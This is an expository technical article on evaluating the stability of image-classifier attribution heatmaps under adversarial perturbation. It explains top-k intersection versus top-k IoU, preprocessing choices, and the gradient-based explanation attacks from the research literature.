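# Measuring Explanation Stability Under Adversarial Attack with Top-k IoU

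## Heatmaps, attacks and what stability means

An attribution map, or heatmap, scores each feature of an input by its importance to a model's output. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and software overlays the scores on the image as colours, hottest where the scores are highest. People use these maps to see what a neural network relied on when it labelled an image. A map is much less useful for this if a change too faint to see can move the hot area elsewhere. Researchers therefore test a map's stability by altering the input slightly, recomputing the map and comparing the two versions, often by counting how many of the k highest-scoring pixels they share.

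### How a heatmap comes about

A classifier computes one number for each class and turns these numbers into probabilities at the last step. An attribution method takes the number for one class, usually the predicted one, and divides the credit for it among the pixels. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no method can do this without assumptions, and the four methods below are based on different definitions of importance.

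The simple gradient method rates each pixel by how fast the class score would change if that pixel's value moved by a tiny amount, ignoring the sign of the change. The method takes little compute, but it fails where the model's output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with one input, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The input accounts for all of the rise in output from 0 at x = 0 to about 0.993 at x = 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so the method rates the input as nearly irrelevant.

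Integrated Gradients deals with this by moving in a straight line from a reference input, often a black image, to the real one. It averages each pixel's slope along the way and multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel's value. In the example, it recovers the full 0.993. In general, its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the reference, so the map depends on which reference is used.

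Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. It works from the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer outputs coarse grids, each showing where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average slope of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. As Fel (2024) points out in *Sparks of Explainability*, the grid of a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, measures only 7 by 7, so the map is smooth and its highest-scoring pixels tend to lie together in a few patches.

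LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It cuts the image into patches, hides random selections of them, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output based on which patches were visible. Each patch's score is its weight in that formula. Because the selections are random, two runs on the same unaltered image can give slightly different maps.

The four methods can disagree on the same image. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A stability score therefore describes one method applied to one model.

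### Attacks on the prediction and attacks on the explanation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter what a network computes from it. The attacker keeps the change within a budget, ε (epsilon), which is usually the most that any single pixel value may change. On the common scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets each value change by about 3 percent of the range. Much of the attack's strength comes from being able to change every pixel by the full amount at once.

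The older and better-known use of such perturbations is the prediction attack, which changes the predicted class. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) gives a typical medical example, in which a model misdiagnosed altered chest X-rays that looked identical to the originals. The perturbation budget was 0.021, or about 5 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An explanation attack aims to change the map while keeping the predicted class the same. In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) credit Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) with introducing the idea in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*.

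In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues trained a network to recognise five findings on chest radiographs, including atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. For one radiograph, the network gave a 58.1 percent probability of atelectasis. The researchers then altered the image so that this prediction held while the heatmap moved towards a square they had chosen in advance in the top right corner. They managed this with all seven attribution methods they tried, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. Over the whole test set, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier separates positive from negative cases, remained at 0.88. A radiologist who uses the heatmap to decide whether to accept the finding would see the same diagnosis with a different explanation.

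Zhang and colleagues also showed two radiologists 270 pairs of images, each an original and its altered version, and asked them to point out the altered one. Some pairs came from these explanation attacks and the rest from prediction attacks. One reader was right 63 times and the other 121 times, while guessing would give about 135 correct answers. The study therefore seems too generous in treating the gap between the readers as a possible sign that experience helps. The higher score is compatible with guessing, but the lower one is too low for that and suggests that the reader noticed some difference and misread it, or passed over some pairs.

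The map can change a lot while the prediction stays the same because the predicted class depends on the values of the class scores, whereas a gradient map depends on their slopes. A curved function can keep nearly the same value while its slope changes direction. In Ghorbani and colleagues' first-order approximation, a perturbation δ changes the gradient by roughly $H\delta$, where H is the Hessian, the table of the score's second derivatives. In a linear model, H is zero and the gradient is the same everywhere, so no perturbation can change the map. Deep networks are strongly curved, and an image has so many pixels that small changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the gradient's direction.

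### The problem as Ghorbani, Abid and Zou posed it

Ghorbani and colleagues released their preprint in 2017 and published the paper at the AAAI conference in 2019. They wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let x be the image, $I(x)$ its attribution map, δ the perturbation and D some measure of how much two maps differ. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \text{Prediction}(x+\delta) = \text{Prediction}(x).$$

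The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value, so the first condition is the budget. The second requires the predicted class to stay the same. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by the sum of its scores before comparing two maps. Otherwise an attacker could produce a large difference by multiplying all the scores by the same factor, which wouldn't change the ranking of the pixels and so wouldn't change the picture a user sees.

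The second condition requires only that the predicted class stay the same, so it allows large changes in confidence. In a two-class problem, a model whose confidence drops from 95 to 55 percent still predicts the same class, but its explanation arguably should change. Ghorbani and colleagues report that confidence did not change significantly in their tests, but the formula does not require this. Later versions of the problem do more to keep confidence stable. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* limits the change in the model's output as well as the change in the image, and Pesce and colleagues make a small change in the predicted probability one of the attack's objectives.

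The formula does not specify D. Ghorbani and colleagues used two quantities to measure the outcome. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all the pixels in the two maps. The top-k intersection counts the pixels that are among the k highest-scoring in both maps, and dividing this count by k gives a share between 0 and 1. Top-k IoU, defined in the next section, divides the same count by a different number.

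They counted only the top pixels because in many settings users care only about the most important features. In their example, software has called a pathology image malignant, and the doctor looks at the section with the high scores and may take a biopsy there. Whether a background pixel ranks 30,000th or 40,000th makes no difference to that decision. But a rank correlation gives each background pixel as much weight as each tumour pixel, and most pixels are background, so a reshuffling that nobody would notice can lower the correlation. The top-k intersection changes only when pixels enter or leave the group that the doctor acts on.

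### Stability and faithfulness

Here, stability means how little an explanation changes when its input changes slightly. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*, a clinical review, instead defines it as repeatability across runs. That test would reveal the randomness in LIME but give a plain gradient a perfect score, however easily an attacker could change it. Fel also studies whether the explanation for an image persists after the model is retrained without that image. A top-k score computed after an attack on the input measures neither repeatability nor stability under retraining.

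A method can have low stability and still calculate its maps correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues explain that a gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, and that the map made after the attack correctly measures the sensitivity at another. They attribute the difference between the two maps to the network itself.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on, regardless of what a human would have looked at. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, strictly requires the map to mark all regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Fel gives the example of a network that recognises cats by the grass around them. A faithful map highlights the grass, which will strike most viewers as wrong. An explanation can also be stable without being faithful. Zhang and colleagues altered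 a radiograph so that the predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1 to 2 percent, but the heatmaps stayed much the same.

### Dividing the change in the map by the change in the input

Counting shared pixels is one way to measure stability. Another goes back to David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola, who argued in 2018 that "similar inputs should lead to similar explanations" and turned the demand into a ratio. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, write it as

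$$S(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\|e_x - e_{x'}\|}{\|x - x'\|},$$

where $e_x$ and $e_{x'}$ are the explanations for the input x and for a nearby input x′ with the same predicted class. The numerator is the distance between the two maps, the denominator the distance between the two inputs, and the maximum picks out the worst neighbour. Mathematicians call a function Lipschitz if such a ratio never exceeds some fixed number, hence the name Lipschitz-style for measures of this type. A high value means an unstable explanation, the reverse of an overlap score. In practice an evaluator often samples a limited number of neighbours (Agarwal and colleagues use 50 per input), and the worst of a sample may be much milder than what a deliberate attack would find.

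The ratio measures how much the scores change, while the overlap measures only whether the same features stay in the top k. If a method multiplied all its scores by ten, the ratio would grow tenfold and the top-k set would not change. If only faint background scores shifted, the ratio would rise while the overlap stayed perfect. The ratio also accounts for the size of the perturbation, but the overlap does not. An overlap of 0.4 therefore has no clear meaning until the evaluator states the budget, and two overlaps obtained with budgets of 2 and 8 are not comparable.

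Agarwal and colleagues criticize the original ratio for ignoring the model's internals and for assuming that the model behaves similarly on any two nearby inputs. They propose three relative measures, each with the percentage change in the explanation as its numerator, which makes methods with very different score ranges comparable. Relative input stability divides this by the percentage change in the input, and relative representation stability divides it by the percentage change in the network's internal activations. Relative output stability divides it by the change in the logits, the scores from which the network computes its class probabilities. They tested the measures on tabular credit, bail and income data. Applying them to images would take some care, because a percentage change is undefined where the original value is zero, and black pixels have values of exactly zero, as do parts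 of Grad-CAM maps.

Agarwal and colleagues' second objection applies to more than the ratio. In a toy example, they trained a small network on two-dimensional points and moved some of the points slightly. The predicted class did not change, but the network's internal representations of some moved points now resembled those of the other class. They argue that the explanation should change in such a case, because the network has reached the same prediction in a different way. Ghorbani and colleagues' attack checks only that the predicted class is unchanged, so a low top-k overlap may mean either that the map is fragile and changed although the model's reasoning did not, or that the map reflected a real change in the model's behaviour.

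## Computing the score from two heatmaps

It is easy to count the top-k positions that the clean map (from the original image) and the attacked map (from its perturbed version) share. The evaluator makes most of the choices that affect the score earlier, when turning the attribution method's output into a ranked list of positions. Two evaluators who choose differently can get different scores for the same attack on the same model.

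### Choosing what the maps explain

Both heatmaps must explain the same class. If the software always explains the top predicted class and the perturbation changes the prediction, the clean map may explain "dog" and the attacked map "wolf", so a low overlap does not indicate instability. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, therefore scores only image pairs that the model assigns to the same class.

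Even for a single class there are two numbers to choose from. Ghorbani and colleagues explain the class score before softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, define their classifier by its output after softmax. For a gradient map the difference matters, because the slope of the probability $P_c$ of class c is

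$$\nabla P_c = P_c \sum_j P_j \left(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_j\right),$$

where $S_j$ is the score of class j before softmax and $P_j$ its probability. The slopes of all the other classes enter the formula, weighted by their probabilities. An attack that puts a different class in second place can therefore rearrange a map of the probability while the slope of $S_c$ hardly moves.

Methods that sample at random, such as LIME, produce different heatmaps for the same image even without an attack. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) ran each method three times on the same inputs to four security systems and measured the average overlap between the runs' top 10 features, or top 50 for a system with a larger input. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third deterministic method returned identical sets and scored 1.0. None of the perturbation-based methods, the family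 that includes LIME, exceeded 0.5, so about half of their top features changed between runs. An evaluator can run such a method twice on the clean image to learn how much of the later loss in overlap is due to sampling. Using the same random seed for both maps removes part of the sampling difference.

### Signs, colour channels and grid size

Attribution scores can be negative, which usually means the pixel counted against the class. Ghorbani and colleagues take absolute values, so their top-k set holds the pixels with the strongest influence in either direction. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar take the k largest values, which excludes strongly negative pixels unless the attribution method has already removed the signs.

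Suppose a pixel's score goes from +0.4 to −0.4, and 0.4 is large enough to rank in the top k by absolute value in both maps. Signed ranking drops the pixel from the set, but absolute ranking keeps it, so the overlap doesn't change even though evidence for the class has become evidence against it. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for networked devices, computes the IoU of the five largest absolute attributions, which it calls Jaccard similarity, along with the cosine similarity of all the signed attributions, which changes when a sign flips.

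A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, and gradient methods score each value, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gets 150,528 scores. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rank all of them and set k to 100, which is the top 0.07 percent. These 100 scores can belong to as few as 34 pixels or as many as 100. If a high score moves from the red to the green value of the same pixel, the overlap falls, although a viewer would see the same spot highlighted.

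Adding the three channels together before selecting the top k leaves 50,176 pixel scores, of which 100 are 0.2 percent. If a pixel has +0.5 in the red channel, −0.5 in the green and zero in the blue, adding the channels and then taking the absolute value gives zero, while taking absolute values first gives 1.0, which may be enough to put the pixel in the top k. Grad-CAM has no colour channels, so the software has to fill the extra channels to compare it with the other methods in a three-channel format. If it repeats each score three times, the top 100 entries cover only about 34 pixels.

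The two maps also need the same grid. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar enlarge Grad-CAM maps to 224 by 224 with bilinear interpolation, which fills each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest cells. One cell of a 7 by 7 grid then corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in all, so the top 100 pixels will often sit around a single peak. The original grid has only 49 cells, so k = 100 would be impossible there. *Soft-CAM* (2025), a study of medical images, enlarges the map to the size of the image, cuts it into patches of 33 by 33 pixels and ranks the patches instead of individual pixels. It uses the patches to compare a heatmap with doctors' annotations, but the same step would work for two heatmaps, and the score would then ignore small movements within a patch.

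All this assumes that a given position shows the same part of the scene in both images. An attack within a small budget leaves everything in place, but rotating or shifting the image breaks the alignment between the maps, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar point out. If an object moves 20 pixels to the right and a hot patch 10 pixels wide moves exactly with it, the old and new patches don't overlap, and the score is zero even though the explanation is arguably perfectly stable. Moving the attacked map back by 20 pixels before the comparison solves this.

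### Normalisation and ties

Software often rescales a map before anyone looks at it, for example by dividing all scores by their sum or their maximum. This cannot alter the top-k set. For any positive constant c and any two scores $a_i$ and $a_j$,

$$c\,a_i > c\,a_j \quad\text{exactly when}\quad a_i > a_j,$$

so every pair of positions keeps its order and the same k positions stay on top. Subtracting the minimum is equally harmless.

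Dividing a heatmap's scores by a constant preserves their ranking only if the constant is positive. The sum of Integrated Gradients scores is negative whenever the model's output is lower on the image than on the reference, and dividing the signed scores by that sum reverses their ranking. Ghorbani and colleagues avoid this problem by taking absolute values before they divide.

Rounding and clipping also create ties between pixels. A heatmap saved as an ordinary greyscale image has 256 levels for 50,176 pixels, so on average 196 pixels share each level. Clipping the map at its 99th percentile, which improves the contrast on screen, gives about 500 pixels the same top value, so an evaluator who wants the top 100 has to choose among these tied pixels.

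With LIME such ties are unavoidable, because every pixel in a segment gets the segment's score. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's settings produce about 100 segments per image, each with about 500 pixels, or 1,500 scores across three channels. A top-100 set therefore usually fits inside one segment, and the sorting routine determines which 100 entries are included. Suppose the attack leaves the top segment unchanged. If the routine always takes tied entries from the top left first, it picks the same 100 both times and the IoU is 1. If it picks at random, the two sets share $100 \times 100 / 1500 \approx 7$ entries on average, and the IoU is about 0.03. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report a mean IoU of 0.072 for LIME on ImageNet photographs. Ties may account for part of this low figure, so it is weak evidence that the attack changed the explanations.

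A fixed order has a weakness too. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, and if both maps have fewer than k positive positions, the routine fills the rest of each top-k set with zeros from the same corner. These shared zeros raise the overlap even though neither map shows anything there. Two all-zero maps would get a perfect score.

For LIME, the cleanest way to handle ties is probably to rank segments instead of pixels, using the original image's segments for both maps. Another option is to break ties at random many times and average the results. An evaluator can also include every position tied with the kth, but the two sets may then differ in size, and the conversion between the two overlap scores no longer holds.

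### From the count to the two scores

Let T be the top-k set of the clean map and T′ that of the attacked map. The top-k intersection p and the top-k IoU, here J, are

$$p = \frac{|T \cap T'|}{k}, \qquad J = \frac{|T \cap T'|}{|T \cup T'|}.$$

The vertical bars denote the number of positions in a set, ∩ denotes the positions in both sets, and ∪ denotes the positions in at least one. Both scores range from 0, when the sets share no positions, to 1, when they are identical.

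The two 4 by 4 maps below are each normalised to sum to 1, with the top four scores in bold. The clean map is on the left and the attacked map is on the right.

| Clean, col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Attacked, col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.06 | **0.20** | **0.16** | 0.03 | 0.05 | **0.15** | **0.19** | **0.13** |
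| 0.05 | **0.14** | **0.11** | 0.02 | 0.03 | **0.12** | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In the clean map, the top four positions form a square in the middle. In the attacked map, the lower right corner of the square has dropped to fifth place with a score of 0.08, and the position at the right end of the second row has replaced it. Three positions are in both sets, so the top-k intersection is 3/4 = 0.75. Five positions are in at least one set, so the IoU is 3/5 = 0.60. The highest score has also moved from the second column to the third, but this affects neither number because both positions remain in the top four.

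In pseudocode, with absolute scores and summed channels, the procedure is:

```
function overlap(model, original, perturbed, k):
    c = predicted class of original
    if predicted class of perturbed is not c:
        return "excluded"
    for each image x in (original, perturbed):
        M = attribution map of x for class c
        M = absolute values of M
        M = sum of M over the colour channels
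        M = M resized to the common grid
        T[x] = positions of the k largest values in M,
               using the stated rule for ties
    m = number of positions in both T[original] and T[perturbed]
    return m / k,  m / (2k - m)
```

### Converting intersection into IoU

The last line of the code uses the fact that both sets have k members. If they share m positions, adding their sizes counts those m positions twice, so the union has 2k − m. Dividing numerator and denominator by k gives

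$$J = \frac{m}{2k - m} = \frac{p}{2 - p}, \qquad\text{and in reverse}\qquad p = \frac{2J}{1 + J}.$$

For a single pair of maps, the two scores therefore give the same information, and the formula no longer contains k. The IoU is lower than the other score except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal.

| Shared positions (k = 100) | Positions in either set | Top-k intersection | Top-k IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
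| 10 | 190 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 170 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 75 | 125 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 80 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 90 | 110 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Confusing the two scores can mislead a reader, because an attack that leaves half the top positions in place gives an IoU of 0.33, which sounds like a much worse result. Labels don't always show which score is reported. A results table in Wang and Kong's paper has rows headed simply "top-k", with a value of 0.47 for Integrated Gradients on a normally trained network. If that value is an intersection, the IoU is roughly 0.31, and if it is an IoU, the intersection is roughly 0.64. Anyone comparing it with a figure from another paper has to go by the definition instead of the label.

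### Averages do not convert

Evaluators usually report the mean over many images, but the formula does not apply to means. For example, method A might keep half of its top positions on each of two images, while method B keeps 90 percent on one image and none on the other.

| | Intersection, image 1 | Intersection, image 2 | Mean intersection | IoU, image 1 | IoU, image 2 | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
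| Method A | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Method B | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.00 | **0.41** |

A is more stable by mean intersection, and B is more stable by mean IoU. Both results are correct and come from the same maps.

The reversal happens because $p/(2-p)$ is convex. Its slope, $2/(2-p)^2$, rises from 0.5 at p = 0 to 2 at p = 1, so one more shared position adds four times as much to the IoU when the overlap is nearly complete as when there is almost none. This favors a method that does very well on some images and fails on others over one with middling results everywhere.

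Convexity also bounds the mean IoU between $\bar p/(2-\bar p)$ and $\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the mean intersection. The mean IoU reaches the lower limit when every image has the same overlap, and the upper limit when every image has either complete overlap or none. Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction, and found that on average only 2 of the top 5 training images stayed in the top 5 at a budget of 8. The mean intersection is thus about 0.4, so the mean IoU must lie between 0.25 and 0.40. Narrowing this range would require the individual results.

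The discrepancy can be small. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, report both means for a related problem. They score training examples by how much each contributes to a model, then compare the top k under two performance measures. For one dataset and k = 20, the mean intersection is 0.62 and the mean IoU is 0.47, while converting 0.62 directly gives 0.45. A difference of 0.02 matters only if two methods' scores are about that close. Attack results may well be more uneven, since an attack can succeed on one image and fail on the next.

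To get an IoU that ranks methods in the same order as mean intersection, an evaluator can divide the total number of shared positions over all images by the total size of the unions. With the same k throughout, this pooled IoU equals $\bar p/(2-\bar p)$ exactly. It is 0.33 for method A and 0.29 for method B, so A leads again. But pooling, like any single average, hides method B's failure on the second image. Publishing the score for each image lets readers compute whichever average they prefer.

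### Regions above a threshold

Some studies use threshold IoU, which selects every position whose score exceeds a fixed value instead of the top k positions. The formula is the same, but the two regions can differ in size, so a map that becomes sharper or more spread out can lose overlap even if its ranking stays the same.

In the clean map from the example, eight positions score at least 0.05. Squaring all the scores and dividing by their new sum produces a sharper map with the same ranking, in which only the four central positions still reach 0.05. The threshold IoU between the two maps is 4/8 = 0.50, while the top-4 IoU is 1. The threshold IoU also depends on normalisation. Without the division, the highest squared score would be 0.04, so no position would reach the threshold and the IoU would be 0.

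Several studies that compare heatmaps with the true location of an object address this dependence on the threshold. *Cascade Learning Localises Discriminant Features in Visual Scene Classification* (2023) cuts each map at a fixed percentile instead of a constant value, so all selected regions cover the same number of pixels. This is top-k selection with k given as a share of the image. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks for disturbances in electrical signals and selects exactly as many positions as the true disturbance occupies. The stated reason is that the IoU should measure only whether the map found the right place, not how large a region the threshold selects. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) avoids choosing a threshold by averaging the IoU over all thresholds, though the region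 can still differ in size from the object at any one of them.

Threshold IoU's sensitivity to the size of the hot region is sometimes an advantage. If a hospital's software colours everything above a fixed score red, a doctor will notice when the red area doubles. Threshold IoU will fall in this case, but top-k IoU can still be 1. However, a low threshold IoU can mean that the hot region moved, grew or shrank, so the evaluator should also report the sizes of the two regions.

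### A localisation test with the same name

"Top-k intersection" is also the name of a test that involves no attack and only one heatmap. It measures the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that fall inside a mask, a hand-drawn outline of the object. *XAI-guided Insulator Anomaly Detection for Imbalanced Datasets* (2024) writes it as

$$\text{tki} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i,j} \left(M_{i,j} \wedge E_{i,j}\right),$$

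where M is 1 inside the damaged part of an insulator and 0 elsewhere, E is 1 at the top k pixels, and ∧ gives 1 only where both are 1. The formula looks just like the stability score, with a mask in place of the second top-k set.

Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, uses the name "Top-K Intersection" for a localisation measure, as the list of measures in *LaFAM* (2024) shows. Someone who picks it to measure stability under attack will get a localisation score instead. *Soft-CAM* calls its patch-based version "top-k localization precision", which is much harder to misunderstand.

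The mask usually doesn't have k pixels, so $p/(2-p)$ does not convert the localisation score into an IoU. If the top 1,000 pixels all fall inside an object of 5,000 pixels, the localisation score is 1 but the IoU is 0.2. The score is also uninformative when the object fills the picture. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of aerial and satellite images, points out that every explanation then gets a 1, however arbitrary.

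A map can have a high localisation score before and after an attack and still be unstable. If the clean map's top 1,000 pixels are on a dog's head and the attacked map's are on its tail, both maps have a localisation score of 1 against an outline of the whole dog, but their top-k IoU is 0.

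## Producing the attacked image

The overlap between two heatmaps depends on both the perturbed image and the attribution method. An attack searches for the perturbation within the budget that gives the lowest overlap, since the evaluator rarely knows which one it is. If the search finds an image whose map overlaps the clean map by 0.2, the true minimum is 0.2 or less. A weak attack can make an unstable map look stable, because its search might stop at 0.8 when the minimum could still be close to zero.

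A better search can find a larger change in the explanation within the same budget. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports that the largest distance between the two Integrated Gradients maps on ResNet101 was 0.69 with 50 random perturbations per image and 2.04 with a gradient-based attack inside the same budget. A larger budget also lowers top-k IoU. In the intrusion-detection study *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, the mean top-5 IoU fell for every model as the perturbation grew.

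### The iterative attack

Ghorbani and colleagues change the image in many small steps, each chosen to move the map further from the clean one. They choose the steps using a smooth quantity D instead of the top-k overlap. The overlap is a count, so it changes only when a pixel enters or leaves the top-k set. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the image. They offer three versions of D.

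The top-k attack uses

$$D = -\sum_{i \in B} I(x)_i,$$

where B is the top-k set of the clean map and I(x) is the map of the current image, scaled to sum to 1. Because the total is fixed, any importance that B loses goes to other pixels, which may then overtake. In the 4 by 4 example above, the clean map's top four positions held 0.61 of the importance before the attack and 0.54 afterwards, and this loss of 0.07 was enough to push one of them out.

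The centre-of-mass attack averages the positions of all pixels, weighted by their scores, and sets D to the distance between this centre and the clean map's centre. In the same example, the centre moves by about 0.3 of a cell, mostly to the right. The targeted attack sets D to the total score inside a region the attacker picks. Ghorbani and colleagues used it to move the high-scoring area from a trailer truck to a cloud above it without changing the predicted class.

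The search then runs as follows:

1. Compute the clean map and, for the top-k attack, the set B.
2. Compute the slope of D with respect to every pixel value, and move each value by 0.5 (on the 0 to 255 scale) in the direction that raises D.
3. Clip any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 300 perturbed images.
5. Discard the images whose predicted class differs from the original's, and return the one with the largest D among the rest.

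Step 2 uses only the sign of each slope, so pixels with tiny slopes move as far as the others and the attack uses the budget everywhere. A pixel value needs 16 steps to reach a budget of 8. The remaining steps mostly move pixels back when changes to other pixels have reversed their best direction.

The attack doesn't check the predicted class until step 5. If the class changes after 20 steps and never changes back, the attack can return only one of the first 20 images, which makes it much weaker than one that can use all 300. Step 5 also picks the image with the largest D, which may not have the lowest overlap. An evaluator who reports top-k IoU can instead compute it for each of the 300 images and keep the lowest. Steps of 0.5 leave fractional pixel values that would be rounded in an ordinary image file, so it's safer to round first and then check the class and the map.

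### Why a small change can move the gradient so far

To show how large the approximate change Hδ in a gradient map can get, where H is the Hessian, Ghorbani and colleagues take a model with a single unit, $S = g(w^\top x)$, where w holds one weight per pixel value and g is a curved function. A perturbation δ changes every pixel's slope by the same relative amount,

$$\frac{w^\top\delta \; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}.$$

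If the attacker moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^\top\delta$ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of fixed Euclidean length, that sum can grow with the square root of the number of pixels, so larger images are more vulnerable.

This model explains the size of the change but not a change in ranking, because every pixel changes by the same relative amount. The map therefore keeps its order and, after normalisation, its exact values. The top-k set can change only if the model has at least two units that respond to different pixels.

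Suppose one unit reads the left half of a 224 by 224 colour image and another reads the right half, each with 75,264 weights of equal size and overall length 1. The score is $S = g(u) + g(v)$, where u and v are the inputs to the two units and $g(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$. A pixel's slope is then proportional to g′(u) on the left and to g′(v) on the right. If u = 0.405 and v = −0.405, these factors are 0.6 and 0.4, so for any k up to half the image, the top k pixels are all on the left. The attacker then lowers u by 0.81 and raises v by 0.81, which swaps their values. S stays the same, but the top k pixels are now all on the right, so the overlap falls from 1 to 0.

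Changing every pixel value by ε moves u by up to 274ε, because the absolute weights sum to $\sqrt{75{,}264} \approx 274$. Shifting u by 0.81 therefore requires changing each value by only about 0.75 on the 0 to 255 scale. If the changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel out and typically move u by only ε.

In the one-unit model, the same direction changes both the map and the prediction most. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the two directions in a deeper network for 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They describe the directions as roughly orthogonal, as unrelated directions in so many dimensions usually are. An attacker can therefore change the map a great deal with little effect on the prediction. Likewise, an attack on the prediction may have little effect on the map.

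### Smoothing ReLU networks during the attack

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A network of such units is piecewise linear. As Sarpong and Commey explain, its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders between pieces. A small perturbation that crosses borders can therefore change the map abruptly.

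Step 2 of the attack, however, needs the slope of the map, which for a gradient method is a second derivative of the score. In a ReLU network, that derivative is zero within each linear piece. Running the attack directly on such a network therefore leaves the image unchanged and gives a perfect overlap, even though the map may be very fragile.

Ghorbani and colleagues get around this by replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation, softplus, while they compute the attack. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, do the same and write it as

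$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right).$$

A larger β brings softplus closer to ReLU. At z = 0, where the gap is widest, softplus gives 0.069 for β = 10 and 0.007 for β = 100, while ReLU gives 0. But a larger β also concentrates the curvature in a narrow band around zero. At z = 0.1 the second derivative is about 2 for β = 10 and only 0.005 for β = 100, so most units again contribute almost nothing to the gradient the attacker follows.

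Dombrowski and colleagues raise β gradually from 10 to 100 during the attack, which they found slightly better than a fixed value but not essential. For DenseNet-121 they used 30 to 300, because at lower values the softplus network's maps did not resemble those of the original. After the search, they test the image on the original ReLU network. An evaluator who scored the softplus network instead would probably overstate the stability, as a bound in the same paper indicates. For two nearby images p and p₀ with the same output,

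$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d_g(p, p_0).$$

Here h is the gradient map scaled to length 1, $d_g$ is the distance between the images along the surface on which the output stays constant, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of that surface, and C depends on the network's weights. A smaller β lowers the bound on how far the map can move. As β grows towards the ReLU case, the bound grows without limit and no longer restricts the map.

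Dombrowski and colleagues altered images to produce a specific heatmap rather than just a different one. For example, they changed a picture of a dog until its heatmap matched that of a cat picture. Their objective adds the squared distance to the target map and a weighted penalty for any change in the network's output. This penalty is stricter than requiring the same predicted class because it also keeps the confidence steady. They attacked 100 images for each of six attribution methods on VGG-16. Every image kept its class, and the median change in the outputs was on the order of 0.001. The method sets no fixed limit on the change per pixel, so a score for a stated budget would also need the clipping in step 3.

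### The original results and the random-noise control

Ghorbani and colleagues tested their attacks on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with SqueezeNet, a small network from 2016. They attacked simple gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network. They used perturbation budgets of up to 8 and scored the results by top-k intersection with k = 1,000.

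The baseline attack added or subtracted the full budget at random for each pixel. At a budget of 8, this noise alone reduced the average overlap to less than 30 percent for all three methods. The mean IoU was therefore also below 0.30, and near 0.18 or lower if the overlap was similar across images. The same noise would barely affect the two-unit model above, so SqueezeNet's gradients must change quickly in very many directions.

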